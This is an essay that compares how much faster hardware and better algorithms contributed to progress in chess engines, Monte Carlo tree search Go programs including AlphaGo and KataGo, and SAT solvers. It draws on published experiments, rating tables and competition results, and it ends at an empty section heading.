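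In the replies, readers asked whether such steep diminishing returns were general to chess or specific to Stockfish. hippke then added data from another engine, Houdini 3, from 2013. Its gain fell below 70 points per doubling beyond about 4 million positions per move, compared with about 1 million for Stockfish 8. This may be because Stockfish 8 needs less search to reach a given strength, including the level where further points are hard to gain.

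### Old programs on fast machines

The reverse test, running an old program on new hardware, was harder. In hippke's match, Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, lost all 1,000 games to a current Stockfish. Such a result shows that one program is much stronger but not by how much, because the rating difference can't be calculated unless the loser scores at least a few points.

Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over those eight years, a good home processor became about eight times faster at running the program. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times as much compute raised its rating by 189 points.

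Turning this into shares requires the total gap between the two versions, which depends heavily on whether it is measured by self-play. The Stockfish developers measured a gap of 631 points by playing new versions against old ones, but the gap was 379 points on a public rating list where many different engines play one another. Self-play gives a larger gap because a new version is tuned partly to beat its predecessor and exploits weaknesses that other opponents may not share. From these figures, hippke concluded that faster hardware explained 30 to 50% of the progress and better algorithms 50 to 70%.

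That calculation probably overstates hardware's share. If both versions earned their ratings on similar machines, the gap between them measures software alone, and the 189 points from hardware should be added to it. Hardware's share would then be 33% (189 of 568 points) using the rating list and 23% using the developers' tests. Counting in doublings of compute gives a similar share, 38%, because software was worth five doublings and hardware supplied three. The shares also depend on whether one upgrades the hardware or the software first, because an eightfold speed-up adds less strength to a program that is already close to the flat part of its curve.

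All the games were very fast, lasting 30 seconds or less. The result may not hold at tournament speed, although hippke expected it to.

### The long-run regression

The regression by Thompson and colleagues covers six decades instead of eight years, but is far less controlled. It uses 31 observations, and a typical program's rating is about 180 points from the fitted line. The slope is 242 points per tenfold increase in compute, or 73 per doubling. Compute grew by 38% a year over the period, which would have added 34 points a year at this slope. Ratings actually rose by 37.6 points a year.

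Hardware and software improved together, and the measure of compute can also hide the role of software. For chess, the researchers counted the positions searched each second, which depends on the program as well as the machine. A program with a quick, simple evaluation appears to have more compute than one with a careful evaluation on the same processor, and the measure leaves out the positions a program avoids searching by pruning well. The ratings also come from two settings. Until 2006 they are based on games against people, and after that on the World Computer Chess Championship, where programs play each other.

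Thompson and colleagues defended a causal reading less with statistics than with the behaviour of people in their five fields. Engineers run tests that show more computing power improves results, and organisations have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on larger machines. This is good evidence that compute helps, but not that it accounts for 88% of the improvement. The researchers noted that chess after 1997 may be an exception, since the cost of the machines peaked with Deep Blue and then fell. Ratings kept rising on cheaper hardware.

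The slowed-down Stockfish's rating gains shrink sharply as compute increases, but the line through six decades of programs is nearly straight. If each of those programs had a similar curve, faster machines alone would have produced smaller and smaller gains. The most likely explanation for the straight line is that programmers kept replacing their programs with better ones before the gains ran out.

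### Learned evaluation and the limit set by draws

One of the largest of these replacements came in 2020, when Stockfish 12 adopted a neural network as its default evaluation, as a reply to *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* points out. Until then, people had written the scoring rules and tuned their weights. The network learns to score positions from a very large number of positions with known scores. It is small enough to run on an ordinary processor, and since a move changes only a few squares, the program can update most of the calculation rather than redo it. The change affected only how Stockfish scores positions, and it still uses alpha-beta search to look ahead.

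This complicates the split between hardware and software. Stockfish 13 has the network and Stockfish 3 doesn't, so some of the gap between them comes from the computation the developers used to generate training positions and fit the network. If a test counts only the compute used during the game, that part of the gap is counted as better software. For this reason, the essay's author had asked for tests that leave out knowledge computed in advance, or at least measure its effect. The replies also mention Leela, an engine built around a larger network. In hippke's earlier tests, it gained slightly more than conventional programs from extra compute but did worse on slow machines.

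For strong engines at normal speeds, estimates of the gain from extra compute have fallen. *the new chess world champion* (2014) reports that people estimated the gain from doubling speed at 50 rating points ten years earlier, and at closer to 30 by 2014. It adds that doubling the number of processor cores gives only about 60 to 65% of the benefit of doubling speed. In hippke's 2021 experiment, the top four doublings each added between 14 and 35 points.

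The gain per ply has also fallen, but for a different reason. A reply to jack512 in *Computer Chess Strength*, a thread on a programmers' forum, put it at about 50 points, compared with Thompson's 246. Modern programs prune so heavily that searching one ply deeper often takes less than twice as long, and each ply is less thorough than Belle's. Comparing Belle's plies with modern ones therefore makes the decline look much steeper than it is.

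Draws make the recent figures hard to interpret. *Time odds matches* reports that 80 to 90% of games between the best engines can end in a draw, as they did in a leading engine championship in 2021. If one engine never loses to another and 80% of their games are drawn, it scores 60%, which the Elo formula converts to a lead of 70 points. If 90% are drawn, it scores 55%, and its lead is 35 points. To show a larger lead than that, it would have to turn some of the draws into wins.

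In the 1990s, some people wrongly predicted that every game between top programs would be a draw once they could search 14 plies. Testers can still measure differences by giving one engine less time, as the same article does with Stockfish 14 and Komodo Dragon 2.5, two of the strongest engines of 2021. The handicap needed to even the match then serves as the measure of strength, and it can keep growing after the scores in matches with equal time have almost stopped changing.

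## Monte Carlo tree search in Go and where it stalled

In 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the best Go programs still needed a large head start against young human players. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the points of a 19×19 grid. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling the last empty point beside it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A weaker player can take a handicap by placing extra stones before play starts, usually no more than nine. *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go* (Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, 2013) traces the early record through yearly exhibition games against young players, many of them training to be professionals. A program first won with 17 extra stones in 1991, and another won with 11 in 1997. By 2000 no program had won with nine, although personal computers had become many times faster over the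 decade.

### Why alpha-beta gained little

A Go player has about 200 possible moves per turn, compared with 37 in chess, according to *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, a 2012 review. With perfect move ordering, a six-ply alpha-beta search evaluates about 16 million final positions if each position allows 200 moves, 187 times as many as if each allows 35, which is close to the chess figure. Ten times the computing power deepens the search by 0.87 of a ply in Go and 1.3 plies in chess. On these figures alone, Go programs should still have improved steadily with faster machines, though more slowly than chess programs.

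Coulom pointed out in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2006) that Go on a 9×9 board has fewer legal positions than chess and about as many moves per turn. Chess methods still failed to produce a program that could beat experienced players on that board, so the number of moves wasn't the main problem.

The harder problem was evaluation. Go stones are all alike, so a program learns little by counting them. A position's value depends on which groups will survive and how much of the board they will surround, and this may not become clear until a hundred moves later. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* rates the best evaluation functions of the time at beginner level. Chess programs wait for a quiet position before scoring it, but Coulom noted that most Go positions are unsettled even when neither side can capture anything. An alpha-beta search therefore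 chose moves using a beginner's judgement of positions, and searching deeper didn't improve that judgement. Couëtoux and colleagues name the lack of a fast but reasonable evaluation function as the main obstacle. Winands, Björnsson and Saito, in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Lines of Action*, likewise include an efficient, knowledge-rich evaluation among the conditions in which alpha-beta does best.

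### Random games in place of an evaluation function

A program can also estimate a position by playing many random games from it to the end, called playouts, and counting the wins. The rules decide who has won a finished game, so nobody has to write an evaluation function. Bernd Bruegmann's program Gobble used playouts in 1993, but it was much weaker than the rule-based programs of its day. A plain average of playouts assumes that the opponent plays at random. If a move wins against 29 replies and loses to the thirtieth, the average rates it highly, even though a competent opponent would play the thirtieth.

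Monte Carlo tree search corrects this by building a search tree from the playouts. Coulom introduced it in Crazy Stone, a program for the 9×9 board. The method repeats four steps until its time runs out.

1. Selection. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves already in its tree, choosing a promising one at each position, until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. Expansion. It adds a new position to the tree.
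3. Playout. From there it plays random or nearly random moves for both sides until the game ends.
4. Backing up the result. It adds the win or loss to the totals for every position it passed through.

The program then usually plays the move it has visited most. Because each pass favours moves that have done well so far, the tree grows deep along good lines of play and stays shallow elsewhere. In the example above, the program would find the thirtieth reply and choose it for the opponent more and more often, and the win rate of its own move would fall. Coulom also kept the chance of trying any move above zero. Earlier programs had permanently discarded moves that looked weak and sometimes discarded a good one, as the selective chess programs did.

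In the same year, Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, supplied the best-known rule for the selection step. They treated each choice of move like a gambler's choice among slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler wants to play the machine that has paid best, but must also try the others in case an early run of bad luck has hidden a better one. Their rule, known as UCT, picks the move with the highest value of

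win rate + c · √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of times the program has tried this move there, and c sets how much it explores. Suppose a position has had 1,000 visits and c is 1.

| Move | Visits | Win rate | Exploration bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| B | 50 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.87 |

The program tries move B next, even though A has the better record, because B's value is still very uncertain after 50 visits. If B keeps winning half its playouts and no other move scores higher, the program gives B about 230 more playouts before A again has the higher score.

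Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the probability of their rule choosing a wrong move approaches zero as the number of playouts grows. In tests on artificial games with B moves per turn and D turns, the rule needed on the order of B^(D/2) playouts to find the right move, about the same as alpha-beta. Its advantage in real Go was that it provided a usable evaluation of positions.

Go programs improved quickly. Before 2006, the strongest ranked at 6 kyu on KGS, an online Go server. Kyu ranks count down to 1 as players improve, then dan ranks count up, and each rank is worth about one handicap stone. When *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* appeared, the program Zen ranked at 4 dan, in the top 5% of about 30,000 players. On the 9×9 board, Fuego beat a top professional without a handicap in 2009. Much of this progress came from additions to the basic method. MoGo, for example, pooled a move's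 results from all the playouts in which it occurred, no matter when it was played. With this addition, known as RAVE, MoGo played best with no exploration bonus (c = 0).

### What a doubling of playouts was worth

Coulom made the first small measurement of how thinking time affected results. Crazy Stone won 25% of its games against GNU Go, a rule-based program, with four minutes per game, 32% with eight and 36% with 16. These gains correspond to about 60 and 31 Elo points, but each match lasted only 100 games, so chance could account for much of the difference between the two gains.

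In *Scalability and Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2010), Bourki, Chaslot and colleagues measured the effect far more precisely. They matched MoGo against a copy of itself that ran half as many playouts per move. The Elo columns below apply the usual formula to their win rates.

| Playouts per move | 9×9 win rate | Elo gain | 19×19 win rate | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 v 1,000 | 71.1% | 156 | 90.5% | 392 |
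| 8,000 v 4,000 | 68.7% | 137 | 84.5% | 295 |
| 32,000 v 16,000 | 66.5% | 119 | 80.2% | 243 |
| 512,000 v 256,000 | 61.0% | 78 | 58.5% | 60 |

On the full board, a doubling at the top of the range gains less than a sixth as much as one at the bottom. The gain starts much higher than on the small board but ends slightly lower. Draws partly explain the decline in chess, but they can't in Go, where the half-point usually added to White's score rules them out. Self-play probably inflates all these numbers, and Bourki and colleagues expected smaller gains against people or other kinds of program. They found a similar decline in Havannah, a board game in which players try to connect edges and corners. With the better of two kinds of playout, 10,000 per move beat 5,000 only 52% of the time, which is within the margin of error of no gain.

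Running the programs on more machines gave similar results. On the full board, MoGo on 32 machines won 95% of its games against MoGo on one, a gain of about 103 Elo points per doubling. On the small board it won 76%, about 40 points per doubling, and going from 16 machines to 32 barely helped. In another parallel program, the win rate against GNU Go rose from 40.5% with one machine running playouts to 70.5% with 16. Corbit converted this to 54 points per doubling in *Intell 48-core CPU scales to 1k cores*, a thread on a programmers' forum. That is smaller than MoGo's full-board gain, which fits the suspicion that self-play exaggerates improvement.

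At the 2009 Computer Olympiad, Zen, running on a single four-core machine, defeated Fuego on ten eight-core machines and MoGo on twenty 32-core machines. MoGo had 160 times as many cores as Zen, but Zen had better playouts.

### The handicap games against professionals

MoGo won the first full-board game against a professional in 2008, with nine handicap stones. Crazy Stone won with seven later that year, and Zen with six in 2010. In March 2012 Zen beat Takemiya Masaki, a professional of the highest rank, with four stones. Crazy Stone then beat Ishida Yoshio in 2013 and Yoda Norimoto in 2014, also with four stones. The handicap fell by five stones in about four years and then stayed the same for two years, although the machines kept getting faster.

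The flattening agrees with the self-play results, although a few games against different opponents measure strength poorly, and a three-stone win might have been possible on a good day. Go programmers estimate that one handicap stone is worth very roughly 230 Elo points for strong amateurs, so four stones are worth about 920. If each doubling of playouts still added 60 points, as in MoGo's last match, closing that gap would take about 15 doublings, or more than 30,000 times the compute. At one doubling every two years, that would take 30 years of hardware progress.

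### Why more playouts did not correct the errors

Averaging more playouts reduces random error but not systematic error. Suppose that Black has already lost a fight, so the correct value is zero, but Black wins it in 45% of random playouts. After 1,000 playouts the program's estimate is 45%, give or take 1.6 percentage points. After 100,000 it is still 45%, give or take 0.16 points.

The tree can correct this error once it contains the whole fight, because the program then chooses good moves for both sides instead of random ones. The program has trouble when a fight is too long for the tree to reach its end. This can happen in a capturing race, where two neighbouring groups are both cut off and each can survive only by capturing the other first. A person can tell who will win by counting the empty points around each group, but a random playout decides the race almost by chance. Graf, Schaefers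 and Platzner, in *On Semeai Detection in Monte-Carlo Go*, attribute the weakness to the long lines of correct play that such races require, and say it is worst when several races are under way at once.

Bourki and colleagues tested MoGo on two races that even a beginner can work out. In one, Black must play in the race to win it, and MoGo chose a correct move in 32% of runs with 1,000 playouts. In the other, Black has already won the race and should play elsewhere. MoGo did so in every run with 1,000 playouts but in only 58% of runs with 30,000, so more compute made its play worse.

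They then gave MoGo a separate routine that solves capturing races. When it added a bonus to the moves the routine recommended, MoGo played correctly in 79% of runs of the first position, but in only 51% of runs of the second with 30,000 playouts. Another version, which discarded every playout that contradicted the routine, never chose a correct move in the second position with 30,000 playouts. None of the versions with the routine won more than half its games against ordinary MoGo. The routine could determine who would win the race but not how the race affected the rest of the board, so solving the race correctly was not enough to fix MoGo's evaluation.

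*Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go*, by Huang and Müller, reports the broadest test of such positions. It gives results for ten leading programs from 2012 and 2013 on special 9×9 positions, with the number of playouts raised from 1,000 to 128,000. One set had 33 positions involving seki, or shared life, in which neither player can attack the other's group without losing their own. Both players should leave the area alone, but a random player eventually makes the losing move there.

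Extra playouts helped most programs only slightly on the seki positions. Fuego, which had no knowledge of seki in its playouts, failed about half of them. Zen and Steenvreter, whose playouts contained a lot of Go knowledge, solved all 33 at their best. Aya was the only program that improved much with more playouts, from 27 positions solved to 32.

Another set had 15 positions in which White is winning because two white groups are both safe with competent play, though either may die in a random playout. If each group survives in 60% of a program's playouts, both survive in only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of them, so White appears to be losing. Huang and Müller counted an answer as correct if the program gave Black a winning chance below a set limit. With the limit at 30%, Fuego solved none of the 15 even with 128,000 playouts. With the limit at 50%, most of the seven programs that reported their estimates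 failed more than half the positions. The programs did better when extra stones made one of the groups clearly safe, because the search could then deal with the other. Zen did by far the best, and its programmers described its playouts as slow but very well informed.

Huang and Müller designed the two-group positions around Fuego's weaknesses, not those of the other programs, which partly explains Fuego's poor score on them. The scores suggest that the quality of the playouts mattered more than their number, which would also explain the Olympiad results.

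### A ceiling or a slow climb

Some programmers denied that there was any ceiling. Kocsis and Szepesvári had proved that the method eventually finds the best move, and MoGo still gained clearly from its last doubling on the full board. The argument became heated in 2011 over Fuego. Richard Segal had played 1,000-game matches between two copies of the program, one with twice as much time as the other, and found that each doubling added less than the one before. He fitted a curve to the results and concluded that Fuego would level off well below expert play. Don (2011), a programmer on the Computer-go mailing list, replied that by Segal's own figures, Fuego with one minute was 41 ranks below the supposed ceiling. That is more than the range from beginner to strong amateur, so either the ceiling was far above expert play or the extrapolation was unreliable.

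Earlier in the same discussion, Don had dismissed the evidence for a limit as anecdotal, because showing one directly would take a few thousand games played at a day per move. Segal himself granted that it may not be possible to distinguish a true limit from extremely slow improvement by fitting a curve. A move can look good for a million playouts before the search finds the refutation, and the program may then need millions more to bring the move's average down. In the worst case, the time UCT needs grows as a tower of exponentials.

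The optimists were probably right in theory that more computing power would keep improving play. But gaining four stones required tens of thousands of times more compute, so for anyone choosing between a bigger machine and a better program, the method had effectively reached its limit.

### What learned evaluation changed

In October 2015, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the professional Fan Hui 5–0 without a handicap. Like earlier programs, it used Monte Carlo tree search, but it added two neural networks. A policy network, trained on the moves of strong human players, guided which moves the search tried. A value network, trained on games that AlphaGo played against itself, estimated who would win from a position. AlphaGo averaged this estimate with the result of a fast playout.

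*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports ratings for versions of AlphaGo with parts removed, playing at about five seconds per move.

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and playouts | 2890 |
| Policy network and playouts | 2416 |
| Policy network and value network | 2177 |
| Playouts without either network | 1457 |
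| Policy network alone, with no search | 1517 |

Adding the policy network to the playouts raised the rating by 959 points, and adding the value network raised it by another 474. With the policy network in place, the program played better using playouts to evaluate positions than using the value network, but it was much stronger using both, probably because the two methods made different mistakes. The policy network alone, choosing moves without searching, was about as strong as a full search that used only playouts.

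In 2017, AlphaGo Zero dropped both the human games and the playouts. It learned entirely by playing itself, using the results of its searches to train a single network that suggested moves and estimated the winner. It reached a rating of 5185 with search, and the same network reached 3055 without it. Search still added more than 2,000 points, but only when combined with a good evaluation. The ratings don't account for the enormous amount of compute used in training, and the same is true of ratings for chess programs with learned evaluation.

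Extra thinking time also seems to have become more valuable again. In *The scaling of Deep Learning MCTS Go engines*, Laskos tested a later Crazy Stone that used a neural network, playing it at ten seconds per move against itself at five. The slower version won 58 of 80 games on a phone and 56 of 80 on a computer 10 to 12 times faster, gains of 168 and 147 points. With so few games, the true gain on the phone could be from about 90 to 270 points, but it is probably larger than the 60 points that MoGo gained from its last doubling on the full board. Crazy Stone was also playing at a much higher level than MoGo.

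### Positions that still defeat KataGo

The open program KataGo, first released in 2019, has made this strength widely available. Three or four strong graphics processors can train a version from random play to amateur dan level in a few days. The full program plays far better than any human in ordinary games.

KataGo still makes systematic errors. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent solely to exploit KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Ordinary amateurs can beat this opponent. It lets KataGo surround a small group with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without computer help during play.

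More search makes the attack less reliable but doesn't stop it. The opponent still won most of its games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. KataGo's developers have since added positions like those the attack creates to its training, which helps against the original attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested that defence, repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of network, but new opponents could be trained to beat each of them.

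## How SAT solvers work and what faster hardware added

Solvers for the satisfiability problem (SAT) look for a way to make a set of logical conditions true at once. They can check a proposed solution in one quick pass through the conditions, whereas chess and Go programs have to estimate who is winning, and more compute can't always correct a bad estimate. Engineers use SAT solvers for many tasks, including searching chip designs and software for faults.

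Each condition is a clause, which requires at least one of several simple statements to be true. Here are three clauses about the variables a, b and c, each of which is either true or false:

- a, or b
- not a, or c
- not b, or not c

A SAT solver has to find values for the variables that satisfy every clause, or show that none exist. Take the three clauses "a, or b", "not a, or c" and "not b, or not c". Two of the eight combinations of values satisfy all three. If a is true, the second clause makes c true, and the third then makes b false. If a is false, the first clause makes b true, and the third then makes c false. Adding the clauses "not a, or b" and "a, or c" rules out both solutions, so the problem becomes unsatisfiable.

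A formula with n variables has 2^n combinations of true and false values, about 10^30 for 100 variables. A program that tried them all could handle only about 3.3 more variables with ten times the compute (log 10 / log 2).

Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed that SAT is NP-complete, making it the first problem known to be so. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, and it can translate every other problem with quickly checkable solutions into that one. A method that solved every SAT problem in time that grew only as a fixed power of its size would therefore solve all those other problems efficiently too. Most researchers believe no such method exists. But this concerns the hardest cases, and problems from engineering are often much easier than their size suggests. Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, in *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, contrast this theoretical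 hardness with the wide range of problems that solvers now handle efficiently.

### From backtracking to clause learning

Until the late 1990s, most solvers that could prove a problem unsatisfiable used DPLL, a method from the early 1960s named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. The program guesses a value for one variable and works out what follows by unit propagation. If all but one of the statements in a clause are false, the remaining one must be true, which may force values in other clauses. If every statement in a clause becomes false, the program has reached a conflict, so it goes back to its latest guess and tries the opposite value. If both values fail, it goes back one guess further.

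DPLL keeps no record of why a guess failed. Conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL, adds one. Take these four clauses:

1. not a, or not c, or d
2. not d, or e
3. not a, or not d, or not e
4. b, or f

A CDCL solver might proceed as follows.

1. Decide. The solver sets a to true, then b, then c. The first two decisions force nothing.
2. Propagate. Since a and c are true, clause 1 forces d to be true. Clause 2 then forces e to be true.
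3. Reach a conflict. Clause 3 is now false, because a, d and e are all true.
4. Learn. Clause 3 forbids a, d and e from all being true, but clause 2 makes e true whenever d is. So a and d can't both be true, and the solver adds the clause "not a, or not d".
5. Jump back. The new clause would have forced a value as soon as a was true, so the solver returns to that point and discards its decisions about b and c. The new clause makes d false, and clause 1 then makes c false. The solver sets b to true again, and every clause holds.

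The value of b had nothing to do with the conflict. A DPLL program would have kept b and switched c to false. If it later changed b, it could try c as true again and reach the same conflict. With 20 irrelevant decisions in between, it could repeat the conflict about a million times (2^20).

A learned clause follows logically from the original ones, so adding it never removes a solution. If the solver reaches a conflict with no decisions left to undo, the problem has no solution. CDCL is still generic search, because the solver adds clauses to the problem but never changes its own procedure.

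### Making clause learning fast

João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced clause learning in their solver Grasp in 1996. *The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) traces the ideas that later solvers added to it. At each step, Grasp chose the variable that would satisfy the most clauses, and finding that variable took a lot of computation.

Chaff, a solver from 2001, made both propagation and the choice of variable much faster. Earlier solvers had to update a clause whenever any of its statements became false. Chaff watches only two statements in each clause, called watched literals. While neither is false, the clause can't force any statement to be true, so the solver skips it. When one becomes false, the solver looks for another to watch. If it can't find one, the other watched statement has to be true. The solver doesn't need to update any clauses when it jumps back,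 because undoing decisions can't make a statement false.

Chaff keeps an activity score for each variable and next assigns a value to the unassigned variable with the highest score. It raises the scores of variables that appear in each newly learned clause and regularly reduces all the scores, so that old conflicts count for less. This rule of thumb takes little computation and keeps the search working on the part of the problem that is causing conflicts.

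MiniSat, from 2003, removes unnecessary statements from learned clauses and updates the activity scores more efficiently. Its code is short and readable, so other programmers could build on it. In 2005, MiniSat won the SAT competition by a large margin when combined with SatElite, a preprocessor that simplifies a problem before the search starts.

SatElite's main technique is eliminating variables. Suppose x appears in two clauses and "not x" in three. The preprocessor combines each clause from one group with each from the other, which gives six clauses without x. If two of these are always true, it can drop them and replace the original five clauses with the remaining four. It makes the change only if the number of clauses doesn't rise. Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2024), in *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving*, call variable elimination the most effective preprocessing available.

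Solvers also have to delete some of the clauses they learn. Each conflict produces a new clause, and keeping them all would slow propagation and fill up memory. Glucose, which won in 2011 and 2012, chooses which clauses to keep by counting how many separate decisions each one connects. The learned clause in the example connects two, because a belongs to the first decision and d followed from the third. Glucose keeps clauses with low counts and deletes many of the others. Deleting a learned clause can't cause a wrong answer, but the solver may have to repeat work, and in theory it might never finish.

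PrecoSAT, the 2009 winner, introduced inprocessing, which periodically pauses the search to simplify the problem again using what the solver has learned. The hard part is deciding when to simplify and for how long. CaDiCaL, from 2019, combined inprocessing with local search, which starts with a value for every variable and changes one at a time to satisfy more clauses. Kissat, from 2020, used fewer simplification techniques but applied them more aggressively. Most solvers since Chaff also restart often, dropping their current decisions but keeping the learned clauses.

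### The Time Leap Challenge

In the Time Leap Challenge, Fichte and colleagues tested whether these ideas had contributed more than faster machines. They compared solvers from 1996 to 2003 running on a 2019 computer with solvers from 2016 and 2019 running on a 1999 computer. The old computer had a 467-megahertz Pentium III processor, and the new one ran at up to 3 gigahertz. By clock speed alone, the limit of 900 seconds per problem on the new machine equals about an hour and a half on the old one. Every run had a memory limit of 512 megabytes.

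The 200 problems came from an existing collection compiled from competitions in 2009 and 2012 to cover a range of difficulty. Many newer problems were too large for the old computer. The table shows how many of the 200 each solver solved.

| Solver | 1999 machine | 2019 machine | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 | 3 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 | 23 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 | 56 |
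| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 | 82 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 | 92 |
| MapleSAT (2019) | 77 | 195 | 118 |

The old solvers on the new machine solved an average of 80 problems, and the new solvers on the old machine solved an average of 94. The new solvers did better in eight of the nine possible pairings. But both groups solved 124 problems when counting every problem that at least one solver in the group solved. Fichte and colleagues concluded that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

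The rows for the old solvers show directly how much more computing power helped unchanged programs, and the gains varied widely. On the new machine, siege solved two and a half times as many problems, zChaff about one and a half times as many, and Grasp hardly any more.

The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote a set of solvers in the same style and without tricks for particular hardware, which allows a cleaner comparison of methods. His DPLL solver, which uses plain backtracking, solved six problems on the old machine and four on the new one, so it gained nothing from about twenty years of hardware progress. His CDCL solver, which adds clause learning, went from 31 to 98. The DPLL solver also benefited when Knuth's preprocessor simplified the problems first, going from four to 45.

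The Grasp row is doubtful. Biere and colleagues found a problem that both Grasp and zChaff wrongly reported as satisfiable, in zChaff's case within a tenth of a second. Fichte and colleagues hadn't checked the solvers' answers, so wrong answers counted as solved problems. If a solver gives a wrong answer almost immediately on either machine, faster hardware can't add to its total. Biere and colleagues also found other contradictions, called the experiment "bogus" and argued that correcting it would make the new solvers look much better.

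Grasp's total of 73 problems solved on the 1999 machine also looks too high, because it is far above the totals for zChaff and siege. In Biere and colleagues' own tests, Grasp solved only 35 of 300 problems from 2011, compared with 108 for a later version of zChaff and 117 for siege. The problems and versions differ, but such a large reversal suggests many of Grasp's 73 answers were wrong.

The choice of solvers probably also made hardware look more important. Fichte and colleagues picked the old solvers partly for their results on modern machines. They left out older DPLL programs such as Satz, which went from solving seven problems to nine, and SATO, which went from 15 to 19. Including these programs would have made faster hardware appear to contribute less. So the finding that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware seems safe, though some of the individual numbers are unreliable.

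### Three decades of winners on one machine

Sakallah and Marques-Silva, the prominent researchers who created Grasp, both said that there had been no major breakthrough in the performance of SAT algorithms "in close to two decades". In response, Biere and colleagues built the SAT Museum. They collected winning solvers from as far back as 1992, repaired the old code so that it would compile and give correct answers, and ran every solver on the same type of 2016 computer, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per problem.

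The next table gives some of their results. The last column comes from Biere and colleagues' 2024 update and covers a large collection of problems that the SAT competition used for its 2022 anniversary.

| Solver | 2002 problems (of 100) | 2022 problems (of 400) | Anniversary problems (of 5,355) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1997) | 3 | 7 | 795 |
| Chaff (2001) | 32 | 47 | 1,715 |
| MiniSat (2006) | 61 | 147 | 2,700 |
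| Glucose (2012) | 71 | 201 | 3,199 |
| MapleSAT (2016) | 74 | 237 | 3,570 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 76 | 266 | 3,784 |
| Kissat (2021) | 80 | 284 | 3,953 |

From MiniSat in 2006 to Kissat in 2021, the number of problems solved rose by 93% on the 2022 set and by 46% on the anniversary set. None of this improvement came from running on a faster machine. Biere and colleagues describe slow progress in most years, with a jump every three to five years. Preprocessing caused a jump around 2006, and local search and more aggressive variable elimination contributed to another between 2016 and 2020.

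The disagreement is partly about the word "breakthrough". Chaff solved more than twice as many anniversary problems as Grasp and nearly seven times as many 2022 problems. No later solver in the table improved as much on the one before it, and all of them still use clause learning. Sakallah and Marques-Silva are right that no new method has replaced clause learning, but the smaller improvements since Chaff are large in total.

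Biere and colleagues acknowledge that they organise or enter the competitions, so evidence of progress serves their interests. Developers also test their solvers on problems from earlier years, which may give newer solvers an advantage on those sets. That advantage can't explain the whole trend, because the winners up to 2021 were developed without the 2022 problems, and their developers probably didn't tune them for the 2002 set.

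A solver's ranking can depend heavily on the choice of problems. The 2023 winner, a version of CaDiCaL, reversed variable elimination by adding new variables where they reduced the number of clauses. It solved 285 of the 400 problems from 2023, compared with 232 for the 2022 winner. On the 2022 problems, however, it solved 272, fewer than each of the three previous winners. Biere and colleagues asked whether entrants had submitted problems that suited their own techniques.

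Some of the improvement also disappears in other uses. One group tested solvers on long series of related questions, such as those that arise when looking for a solution that satisfies as many clauses as possible. The group found that competition winners from 2016 to 2020 did no better than MiniSat except on two families of problems. Marques-Silva was a member of the group, so each side of the argument produced evidence for its own position. In a later study of a different task that also requires repeated solving, CaDiCaL beat MiniSat by a wide margin.

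### Results from 2024 to 2026

A new version of Kissat won all three categories of the main track in 2024, according to the University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals* (2024). In Biere and colleagues' tests that year, a new version of Kissat solved 301 of the problems from 2022 and 290 of those from 2023, more than any earlier solver on either set. The 2023 winner had not led on both sets.

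*The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports 26 entrants in the main track. The winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 327 of 400 problems, and the next two, which also have Kissat in their names, solved 321 and 317. The organisers disqualify any solver that gives a wrong answer and accept a claim that a problem has no solution only if a separate program verifies the proof. Errors like those in the Time Leap Challenge therefore can't inflate these scores.

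The 2026 winner combined Kissat with Satsuma, a tool that finds interchangeable parts of a problem so that the solver doesn't have to search each version separately. The combination solved 276 problems, according to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by a research group that competed in other tracks. The drop from 327 doesn't mean that solvers got worse, because the problems change every year. The 2026 competition could use 300 to 600 problems, according to the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*. The rules (SAT Competition, 2026) also required each team to submit 20 new problems, at least ten of them too hard for MiniSat to solve in a minute but solvable by the team's own solver within an hour. The problems get harder as solvers improve, so only reruns like those in the SAT Museum can measure progress over time.

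Many recent winners build on Biere's open-source code, and the competition gave him a special award for this in 2026, according to the University of Freiburg's *FLoC 2026 Olympics Medals* (2026). A small lead in one year's results may therefore reflect a modest change to shared code.

### Why hardware and algorithms can't be separated

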